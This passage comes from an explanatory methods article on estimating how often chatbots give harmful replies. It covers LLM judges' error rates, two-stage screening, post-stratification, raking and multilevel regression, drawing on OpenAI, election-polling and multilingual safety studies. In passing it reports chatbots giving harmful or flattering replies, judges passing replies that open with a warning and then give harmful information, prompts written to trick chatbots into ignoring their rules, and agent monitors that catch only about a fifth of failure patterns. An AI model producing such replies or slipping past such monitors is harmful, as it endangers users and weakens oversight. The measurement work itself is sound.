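OpenAI's October 2025 estimates have the same weakness, including its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to trade some precision (the share of flags that are right) for recall (another name for sensitivity), accepting some false positives to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. OpenAI published neither the precision nor the recall of its system, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.07% is too high or too low.

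Human labels are imperfect too. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental-health situations for OpenAI, and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. They would surely agree more often about ordinary traffic, most of which is obviously harmless. But for the replies that matter most, a judge's measured sensitivity will depend on which expert supplied the labels.

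A single reviewer may not be accurate enough to validate a good judge. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three reviewers had a lower false-positive rate than one reviewer, by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another. One reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least that share of the harmless items in the test sets. An analyst who treated one reviewer's labels as the truth could not establish that a judge's specificity was 0.99.

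OpenAI also publishes scores on test sets that, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it built around situations its existing models handled badly. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model passed 27.3% of the mental-health test, and the October version passed 92.6%. The August failure rate of 72.7% applies only to these difficult conversations, not to ChatGPT use in general. To estimate a population rate from it, one would need to know how common such conversations are, how typical the selected ones are, and how often the model fails in all other conversations.

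The tests don't reliably measure relative improvement either. Failures on the mental-health test fell by 90% between the two versions, while OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real traffic. One possible reason is that the tests concentrate on conversations that older models handled badly. A new model that failed equally often overall, but in different conversations, would still score better on them.

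Williams and colleagues report failure rates for a later model, GPT-5.4, on hard prompts and in actual use. The hard prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Flagged per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
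| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

No single factor converts one column into the other, and the test found no failures in a category that does occur in use. Hard prompts also did not reliably predict whether a problem was getting better or worse. In 13 cases, the rate in actual use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, and the hard prompts predicted the right direction in only seven. Williams and colleagues got the direction right in 12 of the 13 by taking a random sample of earlier conversations and having the new model rewrite the last reply.

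The rates in actual use are uncorrected shares of replies that a judge flagged. The self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 implies that the judge wrongly flags at most about four in 100,000 harmless replies. That specificity is impressive, but most of the flags could still be wrong.

### Screening in two stages

An analyst can remove most false positives by having people check every flag. In the example, the judge would flag about 1,230 of the 100,000 sampled users, and reviewers would confirm 234 of them. Dividing 234 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 gives 260, the true number of harmed users. Reviewing 1,230 users is much less work than validating 48,000, and the judge's specificity no longer affects the estimate. The estimate still depends on knowing how many harmed users the judge missed.

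Larger projects often use a cheap model for the first stage and a stronger one for the second, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 1.5 million Claude conversations. The first model should flag generously, because the second never sees what it rejects. To measure the loss, the analyst draws a random sample of the rejected units and runs the second stage on them:

$$\text{estimated misses} = \text{units rejected} \times \frac{\text{harmful units found in the recheck}}{\text{units rechecked}}$$

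*sharetrawl* labelled conversations in two stages in September 2026. A small model, GLM-5.3-flash, first scored each conversation and rejected 151,783. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the rest from 0 to 100, and any conversation scoring 50 or above was flagged. This flagged 14,998 of 243,997 conversations, or 6.15%. When Opus scored 2,000 of the rejected conversations, it flagged one.

One in 2,000 is 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.28%. Applied to all the rejected conversations, this rate implies about 76 missed flags, or 429 at the upper end of the interval. Including them raises the total from 6.15% to about 6.18%, or 6.32% at the upper end, so the first stage missed very little.

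The same recheck would be far less reassuring for a rarer harm. Suppose the first stage rejected 95,000 of the example's 100,000 logged users, the second confirmed 210 harmed users among the rest, and a recheck of 2,000 rejected users again found one who had been harmed. The estimate would be about 48 missed users, but the upper end of the interval would be almost 270. The harm rate in the log could then be anywhere from 0.22% to 0.48%. Single categories in *sharetrawl* have a similar problem. Only 483 conversations carry its label for cyber-related harm, so a few hundred misses in that category could nearly double its count while hardly changing the total.

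The recheck also compares the first model only with the second. No human checked the *sharetrawl* labels, so although 6.32% is an upper limit on the share Opus would flag, the true share of harmful conversations could be higher or lower. The labels on 84% of the flagged conversations include misinformation, which a judge can't always verify from the text alone.

A first stage with low sensitivity can make a product look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions and finds that they detect only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true share of defects would be between 29% and 56%. That range is only a rough illustration, because the formula needs a sensitivity measured over individual turns and the one used here was measured over types of failure. In one setting the judge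 flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a rate from that.

### Judges that are less accurate for some groups

So far we have assumed that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone. Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested this assumption across languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's labels with those of human annotators on replies from two chatbots in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

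Accuracy also varied by subject. Disagreement was highest on privacy in English and on attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules in the other languages. Many of the prompts were written to elicit harmful replies, so these percentages can't be used as error rates for ordinary traffic.

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), the safety classifier Qwen Guard agreed with human annotators on all 50 Korean replies but on only 70% of the 50 Swahili replies. The annotators read the Swahili replies in Korean translation, which may explain part of the gap.

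Comparing false positives alone isn't enough. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems on hate speech in eleven languages. They found that if researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A system that flags almost nothing in a language will rarely flag harmless text, but it will also miss most of the harm.

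Differences like these matter for post-stratification because it relies on the rate in each cell. Even a judge that is equally accurate for everybody makes groups look more alike than they are. At the example service, it would flag 1.18% of younger users and 1.71% of older ones, although the true rates differ by a factor of four. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this distortion if the analyst applies it to both groups with the right error rates. Suppose, though, that the judge's specificity is 0.98 for older users, perhaps because they ask more about medicines and it mistakes ordinary advice for dangerous advice. The analyst validates the judge on a random sample of the log, estimates an average specificity of 0.989 and uses it for everyone.

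| | Under 35 | 35 or over | Log sample | Reweighted to all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.20% | 0.80% | 0.26% | 0.44% |
| Flagged share | 1.18% | 2.70% | 1.33% | 1.79% |
| Corrected with the average specificity | 0.09% | 1.80% | 0.26% | 0.77% |

The corrected rate for the log sample is exactly right, but only because the errors in the two groups cancel out when nine-tenths of the users are young. A check of the overall figure would therefore miss these errors. Reweighting changes the mix of users, so the errors no longer cancel, and the final estimate is 0.77% instead of 0.44%.

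*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction produces an error proportional to 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the error is largest for weak judges. In a comparison of two language models' answers to biology questions, the judge distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other, and a shared correction ranked the worse model first with high confidence. An analyst who used one correction for two age groups could reverse their order in the same way.

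Analysts should estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately in each cell, from units drawn at random within it. Dobi and colleagues take their validation units from the same probability sample as the estimate, because the judge's error rates can be different on a convenience sample. Annotators should not see the judge's label before giving their own. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed it, which tends to pull people's answers towards the judge's. Too few labels in a cell can also produce impossible corrected rates. In the same paper, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three items, and three of the catalogue's four corrected rates were negative.

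If there are too many cells to validate separately, the analyst can combine those in which the judge behaves similarly. The analyst can also treat the specificities of different samples as draws from a common distribution, which moves estimates for small samples towards the average. Gelman and Carpenter proposed this for antibody tests, and *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) describes it.

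Analysts should also divide human labels among groups by each group's share of the population, which may differ from its share of the log. In the example, older users make up 10% of the log but 40% of the service's users. An analyst who can collect 10,000 human labels, and expects the judge to be about equally accurate in both groups, should use about 4,000 on older users' conversations. A random sample of the log would include only about 1,000 of these.

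## Reweighting the sample by known attributes

Once an analyst has a reliable harm rate for each group of logged users, post-stratification combines these into one rate for the whole user base. The groups are *cells*, each made up of users who share the same values of the weighting attributes, such as women aged 18 to 24. If $N_j$ of the service's $N$ users belong to cell $j$, and $\hat\theta_j$ is the harm rate among the logged users in that cell, the estimate is

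$$\hat\theta_{PS} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat\theta_j$$

The fraction $N_j/N$ is the cell's *population share*. Suppose for now that the example service's log records every user's true age and that the harm labels are correct. Then

$$0.6 \times 0.2\% + 0.4 \times 0.8\% = 0.12\% + 0.32\% = 0.44\%$$

This is the true rate, whereas the raw rate was 0.26%.

The analyst can get the same answer by giving each logged user a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the log. Younger users get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and older users get 0.4/0.1 = 4. The 180 harmed younger users then count as 120 and the 80 harmed older users as 320, for a total of 440 in 100,000.

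The method makes two assumptions, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) set out in *balance*, a guide to Meta's software package for weighting surveys. Selection must be ignorable within each cell, meaning unrelated to whether a user receives harmful outputs, and every member of the target population must have had some chance of entering the sample. Both assumptions hold for the example service by construction, but an analyst with a real log has to justify them.

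### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few people's results count for a lot. The usual measure is the *design effect* of the survey statistician Leslie Kish, the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. Here the average weight is 1, so the design effect is

$$0.9 \times 0.67^2 + 0.1 \times 4^2 = 0.4 + 1.6 = 2$$

The weights double the variance, so the effective sample size falls from 100,000 to 50,000. The 95% interval would then be 0.38% to 0.50%.

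Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as Sarig and colleagues point out. In the example they are related, because older users have both a larger weight and a higher harm rate. Adding up the variance cell by cell gives a slightly wider interval, 0.37% to 0.51%, which is what a simple random sample of about 32,000 users would give.

That is still a good trade, because the raw rate is typically off by as much as the rate from a random sample of only about 1,300 users.

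About 94% of the variance comes from the 10,000 older users. Logging another 10,000 of them would reduce the margin of error from 0.07 to 0.05 percentage points, while logging another 900,000 younger users would leave it at 0.07.

Analysts sometimes *trim* large weights to reduce the variance, though this adds some bias. Capping the older users' weight at 3 would raise Kish's effective sample size to about 62,000 but lower the estimate to 0.40%.

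### Thin and empty cells

Two cells are easy to fill, but adding gender, country, subscription plan and main subject could produce thousands, many with few or no logged users. Suppose a cell of users over 35 makes up 1% of the service's users, but only five of them are in the log. Each of the five represents 20,000 users. If the cell's true harm rate is 0.8%, there is a 96% chance that none of the five received a harmful output, in which case the cell adds nothing to the overall estimate. If one of them did, the cell's estimated rate is 20%, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall estimate, almost half of the true rate for the whole service.

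An empty cell has no observed harm rate. The simplest remedy is to merge it with a similar cell, which assumes that the two have the same rate. For the simpler of the methods it compares, *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) follows a common rule of merging categories until each has at least 5% of respondents. For example, it groups American states into four regions.

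Merging groups can undo the correction. If the analyst merged the example's two age groups, every user would have the same weight and the estimate would return to 0.26%.

### Raking

Post-stratification requires the population share of every combination of attributes. A provider may publish how many users are under 35 and how many pay for a subscription, but not how many under-35s pay. *Raking* requires only the separate totals. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the totals for the first attribute, then adjusts the new weights to match those for the second. The second step disturbs the first match, so the analyst repeats both until the weights stop changing.

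Suppose 80% of the example service's users have free accounts, and the log divides as in the first column below.

| | Log | After matching age | After matching plan | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, free | 72,000 | 48,000 | 60,000 | 54,700 |
| Under 35, paid | 18,000 | 12,000 | 6,700 | 5,300 |
| 35 or over, free | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 25,300 |
| 35 or over, paid | 6,000 | 24,000 | 13,300 | 14,700 |

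The final column has the correct totals, 60% younger users and 80% free accounts, but the four cells may still be wrong. In the log, the odds of paying are six times as high for older users as for younger ones, and raking keeps that ratio at six even if the ratio among all users is different. *Bayes-raking* (2019) explains that the method takes such associations from the sample, so they include the sample's random error. This matters when harm depends on a combination of attributes, for example if older people with free accounts are at particular risk. Sparse tables and inconsistent published totals can also prevent the weights from converging.

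A cruder shortcut is to multiply each age group's share of users by each plan's share, as though age and plan were unrelated. This would put 32% of users in the cell for older people with free accounts, compared with 25% under raking.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) keeps the small cells but estimates their rates with a statistical model. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used it on answers to political questions from people using their Xboxes. The procedure has four steps when applied to harm.

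1. Divide the population into cells. The Xbox study combined sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the previous election, which gave 176,256 cells for 345,858 respondents, or about two people per cell.

2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the attributes. With $p_j$ as the harm rate in cell $j$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha + a^{\text{age}}_j + a^{\text{country}}_j + a^{\text{plan}}_j$$

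The left side is the logarithm of the odds of harm. Each age group, country and plan has its own effect, which applies in every cell that contains it. For each attribute, the model treats the effects as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data.

3. Use the fitted model to predict a harm rate for every cell, including the empty ones.

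4. Average the predictions by the cells' population shares, exactly as in ordinary post-stratification.

The normal distribution in the second step pulls each estimate towards the average, strongly if it is based on few people and hardly at all if it is based on many. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The cell with five logged users, one of them harmed, has a raw estimate of 20%. If the model gave the evidence from other older users the same influence as 500 extra observations at a rate of 0.8%, the estimate would fall to (1 + 4)/(5 + 500), or about 1%. The cell's contribution to the overall rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.01 percentage points.

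Even if the cell's rate really is unusual, the model will pull its estimate towards the average, and the estimates for cells with the fewest logged users will move furthest. This is a bigger worry for rare harms than for elections. About half of the Xbox respondents supported each main candidate, whereas the example service's log contains only 260 harmed users, or about five for each of 50 countries. With so few, the model could estimate differences between countries only poorly.

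### Where population shares come from

The shares must describe the service's users, who differ from the general population. If only 30% of adults in the example service's country are under 35, weighting to the census would give 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 0.8% = 0.62%, which is as far above the true rate as the raw rate was below it.

Election researchers have the same problem, because voters differ from residents. Wang and colleagues took their shares from exit polls of 101,638 voters at the previous election. They chose the exit polls over the government's population survey because the survey doesn't record party. The exit polls were four years old, but the researchers could have used them to make a forecast before the election.

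The best source of user counts for a chatbot is the provider's records, which give exact numbers by plan, country and days of activity, though ages are often whatever the user typed when signing up. An outsider has to rely on the figures the provider publishes, which must be in the same unit as the rate being estimated.

Without such records, an analyst can multiply census counts by usage rates from a survey. In the example, if adults under 35 are 3.5 times as likely as older adults to use the service in a given week, they make up 30% of the population but 60% of users. If a survey put the ratio at 2.5, their share would be 52% and the estimated harm rate 0.49%. With two cells, the error in the estimate is the error in the share multiplied by the difference between the cells' harm rates.

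The think tank Rethink Priorities collected data of this kind from 1,370 American adults in November 2024. Its report, *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, used MRP to estimate that 47% of American adults had tried a language model and 40% had tried ChatGPT. People aged 18 to 24 were more than three times as likely as those over 64 to have tried ChatGPT, but only a little over twice as likely to have tried any model, so the shares for one product may not apply to another. Having tried a chatbot is also a poor proxy for weekly use, which Rethink Priorities put at 29% of adults on a cautious reading of the answers.

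Rethink Priorities warns that its online panel may be more interested in technology than the public is, in ways its weighting could not correct. Only 1.1% of its respondents used the internet less than several times a week, compared with 6.1% of the population. Figures reported by Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues imply that 34% of Americans had used ChatGPT by June 2025. Rethink Priorities' estimate from seven months earlier was 40%, so its panel probably did overstate use. For weighting, an overstatement matters only if it is proportionally larger in some cells than in others, since doubling every cell's rate of use would leave each cell's share of users unchanged.

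### Moving a rate to another user base

Analysts sometimes apply a rate measured on one service to the users of another. Mengesha and colleagues did this to estimate how many conversations Americans have with chatbots about suicide. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed 18% of these users were American, then divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end. They then applied OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% to all of these users.

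The calculation takes the 0.15% rate, which comes from ChatGPT users in all countries, and applies it to users of all chatbots in the United States. It doesn't divide users into cells, so it assumes that the average rate is the same across countries and chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide differences by platform and age. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, is small but popular with teenagers, and most of the prominent suicides that families or reporters have blamed on a chatbot involved teenagers.

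The assumption also matters more as ChatGPT's share of the market falls. If the true rate on other services were 0.30%, the average for all users would be 0.19% when ChatGPT had 75% of the traffic and 0.21% when it had 60%. The same mistake would therefore understate both the number of conversations and its growth.

Weighting by age would relax the assumption. The overall rate could then differ between services, as long as people of the same age had the same rate on each, a condition that statisticians call *transportability*. The condition is fairly plausible for the share of users in distress, which depends mainly on who they are, but much less so for the share who receive a harmful reply, because another service's model writes the replies.

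Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's test results to every chatbot's replies. They assumed that 60% of replies in these conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that. By their estimate, bad replies grew by a factor of about 1.7 while the conversations tripled, so they concluded that chatbots had become less harmful per conversation. The user counts and the 0.15% enter both totals and largely cancel out, so this conclusion depends mainly on how OpenAI's test scores differed between successive models. Those scores contain no information about how other companies' chatbots behaved.

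### How well reweighting has worked

Elections are a good test of these methods because the true answer is known afterwards. Wang and colleagues used a skewed sample from the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The unadjusted responses suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won. After MRP, the estimate on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. Across the states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points.

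The adjustment had an unusual advantage because respondents had stated their party, ideology and previous vote, which predict a person's next vote far better than age or sex. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) compared two adjustments of the same Xbox data, one by demographics alone and one that also included party. With the demographic adjustment, Obama's support fell steeply after the first televised debate. Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, note that researchers now attribute much of such movement to changes in who answers polls. Fewer of a candidate's supporters respond after the candidate has a bad week. Chatbot logs could show false trends in the same way if publicity about a harm changed who donated or shared conversations.

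The Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, did much worse in 2024 with a far more balanced sample. The organisers built the sample by drawing a profile at random from census data on adults, finding the most similar member of an online panel, and repeating the process. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), Jay Chooi examined the matched sample without the survey's final weights, because these use the election result. The sample understated Donald Trump's vote across the states, with a typical error of 11 to 13 percentage points depending on which respondents were counted. The typical error for Kamala Harris's vote was 5 to 7 points.

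Chooi explains the size of the errors with an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the outcome. When the outcome was voting for Trump, $\rho$ averaged only −0.0044 among all respondents. But the survey had just 4,222 respondents in Texas, where 11.4 million people voted, so the square root is about 52. A correlation of that size produces an error of about 11 points, roughly what we would expect from a random sample of 19 people. By this measure, every state had an effective sample size between 12 and 22, including California, which had more than 4,000 respondents.

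Metrick and Wang applied multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) to people in the same survey who had voted, according to official records. They used age, gender, race, education and region, along with how each congressional district and state had voted in the previous election. The results still understated the Republican share of the two-party vote by an average of 16 points in 2020 and a similar amount in 2024. Part of the error came from partial pooling, which made the districts look too alike. Most of it came from Republicans being less likely to enter the sample than Democrats with the same characteristics. In 2020, their odds of appearing in the sample were about 0.6 times those of Democratic voters.

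That corresponds to a selection ratio of about 0.6. If harmed users of the example service were that much less likely to enter the log within each age group, post-stratification would give about 0.26% instead of 0.44%. The estimate would then match the raw rate, even though the analyst had weighted by the right attribute with the right shares.

Metrick and Wang could correct much of the error because they knew the result of the previous election. They calculated the adjustment that would have corrected the 2020 estimates and applied it unchanged to 2024, after which their 95% intervals contained the true result in 98% of districts. Chatbot logs don't come with a known true rate of harmful outputs from which to calculate such an adjustment.

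In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that gives some idea of how often ordinary intervals fail. They treated 1.5 million Californian census records as a complete population and repeatedly drew samples of about 74,000. A person's chance of being sampled depended partly on income relative to the poverty line, which the methods could not use. From each sample, they estimated the share of people with public health coverage in each of 281 areas, weighting by age, race and sex.

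| Selection | Error in the raw rate | Share of 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3 points | 78% |
| Typical | 6 points | 38% |
| Extreme | 19 points | 0% |

The intervals in the last column come from a version of MRP that also models who enters the sample. The "typical" case has the average error that earlier researchers found in real opt-in surveys. In that case, most intervals missed the true value, even though the model had tens of thousands of observations and exact population shares.

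### When reweighting adds noise

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) tested reweighting in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*. They used posts from 6 million Twitter users to predict four measures of health in about 2,000 American counties: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of people in poor or fair health. Without weighting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the true values.

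They then guessed each user's age, gender, income and education from the posts, and weighted the users to match their county's census. Weighting by age reduced the average correlation to 0.487, and weighting by income to 0.599. Weighting by gender made almost no difference, and weighting by education raised the correlation slightly to 0.648. Every combination of attributes they tried made the predictions worse.

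Giorgi and colleagues trace this to two causes. The model that guessed ages pulled its answers towards the average of its training data, so it placed very few people in the older groups, and those few received enormous weights. Many groups were also tiny, because some counties had only 100 users. Three changes helped:

- They stretched the guessed ages and incomes until their distribution matched what surveys say about Twitter users nationally.
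- They merged neighbouring groups until each had a minimum number of people, usually 50.
- They added a few imaginary users with the county's census make-up to each sample before calculating the weights, which moves every weight towards 1. If one user in a sample of 100 represents a group with 10% of the population, that user's weight is 10. With ten imaginary users added, it is 5.5.

The best version weighted only by income and education. It explained 53% more of the variation in life satisfaction than the unweighted model, and 18% more on average across the four measures. Correlation across counties doesn't directly measure the error in a single rate, because a correction could remove bias from every county and still lower the correlation by adding noise. But weighting adds noise to a single rate too, and an analyst can expect a lot of it when weighting by a badly measured attribute with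 many categories.

### Choosing the cells

An attribute can remove bias only if it is related to both harm and selection. The error in the raw rate that weighting by an attribute removes is

$$\sum_j (\text{share of log}_j - \text{population share}_j) \times \text{harm rate}_j$$

For age at the example service, this is (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.2% + (0.1 − 0.4) × 0.8% = −0.18 percentage points. If the cells have equal harm rates, or if the log already has the right proportions, the sum is zero and the weights only add variance. For this reason, Sarig and colleagues advise leaving out attributes unrelated to the outcome.

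Opinion polls are usually reweighted by demographic attributes. Testing whether these attributes suit chatbot harms requires conversations from people whose age and gender are known, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected for their study of health advice. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdwork site. The participants donated their full chat histories and stated their age and gender. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 from 754 people were about health. One language model sorted these by type of question, and another scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or lower.

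The last three columns below show how strongly each attribute was related to high-risk conversations, measured by *Cramér's V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

| Country | High-risk conversations | Users with at least one | Type of question | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 58.3% | 0.26 | 0.12 or less | No clear difference |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 58.5% | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
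| Nigeria | 20.6% | 51.6% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 61.7% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The second column covers only people with at least one health conversation. For an outcome with two values, the square of V is the share of variation that lies between groups. The type of question therefore accounts for 7% to 13% of the variation in risk, and age for less than 2%. Between 40% and 48% of conversations about a specific condition and its care were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of requests for general health information.

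Because of these differences, a log with 10 percentage points too few conversations about conditions and 10 too many requests for general information would have a high-risk rate about 3 points too low. If women's share of conversations were 10 points too low, the rate would change by only about 0.2 points in Brazil. In Nigeria it would fall by 1.8 points, because 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk compared with 10.0% of men's. Even in Nigeria, the type of question was more strongly related to risk than gender was.

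The participants were paid volunteers, and some groups were small, with only 36 people over 35 in India and 21 in Pakistan. The weak results for age in those countries are therefore less certain than they might seem from the thousands of conversations.

The rubric can also change which attributes matter. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored 5,657 of the conversations using what the user had disclosed in earlier chats, fitness advice went from one of the safest types to one of the riskiest. After adjustment for the type of question and the original score, conversations with people over 35 were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk group as those with people aged 18 to 25. Older users had disclosed more illnesses and medicines. Age is therefore worth including in the cells if replies are scored on whether they are safe for the particular person, but it may add little if they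 are scored without information about the user.

Model version is another attribute to consider for weighting. In Brazil, the high-risk share rose from 6.2% of conversations with GPT-3.5 to 34.6% with GPT-5.1, and the smaller "mini" models generally did worse than the full-sized ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of the period when people used it. Even so, an analyst estimating the current rate should weight by model and drop retired models, since their population share is now zero.

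Amount of use matters most when the rate is a share of users. In the earlier example, users with one conversation a week had a weekly risk of 0.1%, and users with twenty had a risk of about 2%. If the heavier users make up a tenth of the user base but half of the log, the raw user rate is about 1.0%, while the true rate is 0.3%. Weighting by amount of use would remove the whole error, but weighting by age would not help if heavy users are equally common at every age. Providers also know users' activity levels more precisely than their ages.

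Unlike age, subject and use have the drawback that the chatbot can influence them. A user who receives a flattering but harmful reply may come back more often that week and move into a cell for heavier users. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by asking people their party before their first poll, so that they couldn't change the answer to match a new choice of candidate. An analyst can likewise measure use in the weeks before the study week and classify each conversation by the user's opening message. For a user rate, the analyst also has to turn subject into an attribute of the person, such as whether they asked about a medical condition in the previous month.

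Analysts should therefore weight by subject and usage first when harm depends mainly on what people ask and how often, and when the provider publishes the shares for those cells. The Nigerian results are a reason to keep demographic cells too if the log is large enough. However, analysts would usually have to guess gender from something like a first name before they could weight by it.

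## Inferring users' attributes from names, text and metadata

An analyst can guess a user's gender from a first name, country from an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and almost any attribute from the user's messages. But first names usually exist only in account records, which outsiders can't see. Publishers often scramble or remove IP addresses, though WildChat's publishers kept each user's approximate location. Every log contains messages, but a language model needs many from the same person to guess their attributes, and most of WildChat's apparent users had only one conversation.

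### First names

A name dictionary records how often women and men have each first name. The tools used in *The Legibility Gap* (2026) return different kinds of results. The library gender-guesser gives one of six labels: female, male, mostly female, mostly male, evenly split or unknown. Another tool gives a probability and the number of records it is based on. A third, Genni, also accepts a surname or country, because some names are associated with different genders in different cultures. Andrea, for instance, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

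To infer users' gender for *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues looked up first names in several sources, including the US Social Security Administration's records of baby names (Harvard Gazette, 2025). They marked a name as unknown if it was ambiguous or missing from the sources and, according to Quartz, left out everyone with an unknown name. In its Signals data, OpenAI accepts a name only if more than 95% of people with it are of one gender.

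Among the remaining users, about 80% had masculine names soon after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the feminine share at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. These shares are correct only if the dictionaries recognise women's and men's names equally often. If $w$ is the true share of women, and $c_w$ and $c_m$ are the shares of women and men whose names the dictionaries can classify, then

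$$\text{reported share of women} = \frac{w\,c_w}{w\,c_w + (1-w)\,c_m}$$

If half of users are women, and the dictionaries classify 80% of women's names but 74% of men's, the reported share of women would be 52%. A small difference in coverage could therefore produce the apparent majority. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 37%, because the ratio of women's coverage to men's, $c_w/c_m$, would have had to grow by a factor of 1.8 in eighteen months. The figures are good evidence that the gender gap narrowed, but weak evidence that women overtook men. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reported that women now used ChatGPT slightly more, but noted that names are not an accurate measure of gender.

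The share of users whose names can be classified also varies by country. When OpenAI compares countries, it omits those where it can classify fewer than half of active users' names. A global share calculated from classifiable names gives these countries too little weight.

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) shows how an analyst might check whether the exclusions matter. The researchers asked crowdworkers to infer gender from usernames on a programming forum and compared their answers with those of a name tool. The crowdworkers could assign a gender to 17 names that the tool couldn't, and they read 14 of them as male. About eight in nine of the names the tool could assign were male too, so leaving out the 17 would have changed the ratio very little. The sample is small, and the crowdworkers were also guessing.

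For reweighting, the analyst should classify names in the log by the provider's rule, since a looser rule would put different people in each cell. Users with unknown names still belong to the target population, so ideally the provider would also publish their share and they could form a third cell. An analyst who drops them assumes that their harm rate matches everyone else's, which is doubtful if they mostly live in particular countries and write in particular languages.

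A user's name can also affect the chatbot's reply, because ChatGPT can store it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared the replies of OpenAI's models to the same prompts under different names. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of replies to random English prompts showed a harmful gender stereotype, so the effect of names is unlikely to matter for most harm rates. It could matter for a rubric about stereotypes, particularly in fiction, where the rate for one older model was above 2%.

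### IP addresses and account records

OpenAI estimates users' locations from the IP address attached to each request, and warns that virtual private networks (VPNs), proxies and mobile networks can make these estimates wrong. The errors are unlikely to be random. Someone in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT may reach it through a VPN, and then counts as a user in the VPN server's country. IP addresses also show where people connect rather than where they live, so a Brazilian on holiday in Portugal counts as a user in Portugal.

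OpenAI's published age statistics rely on the ages users report and exclude anyone who reports none. The company also uses a system to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals linked to the account, and its prediction can change over time.

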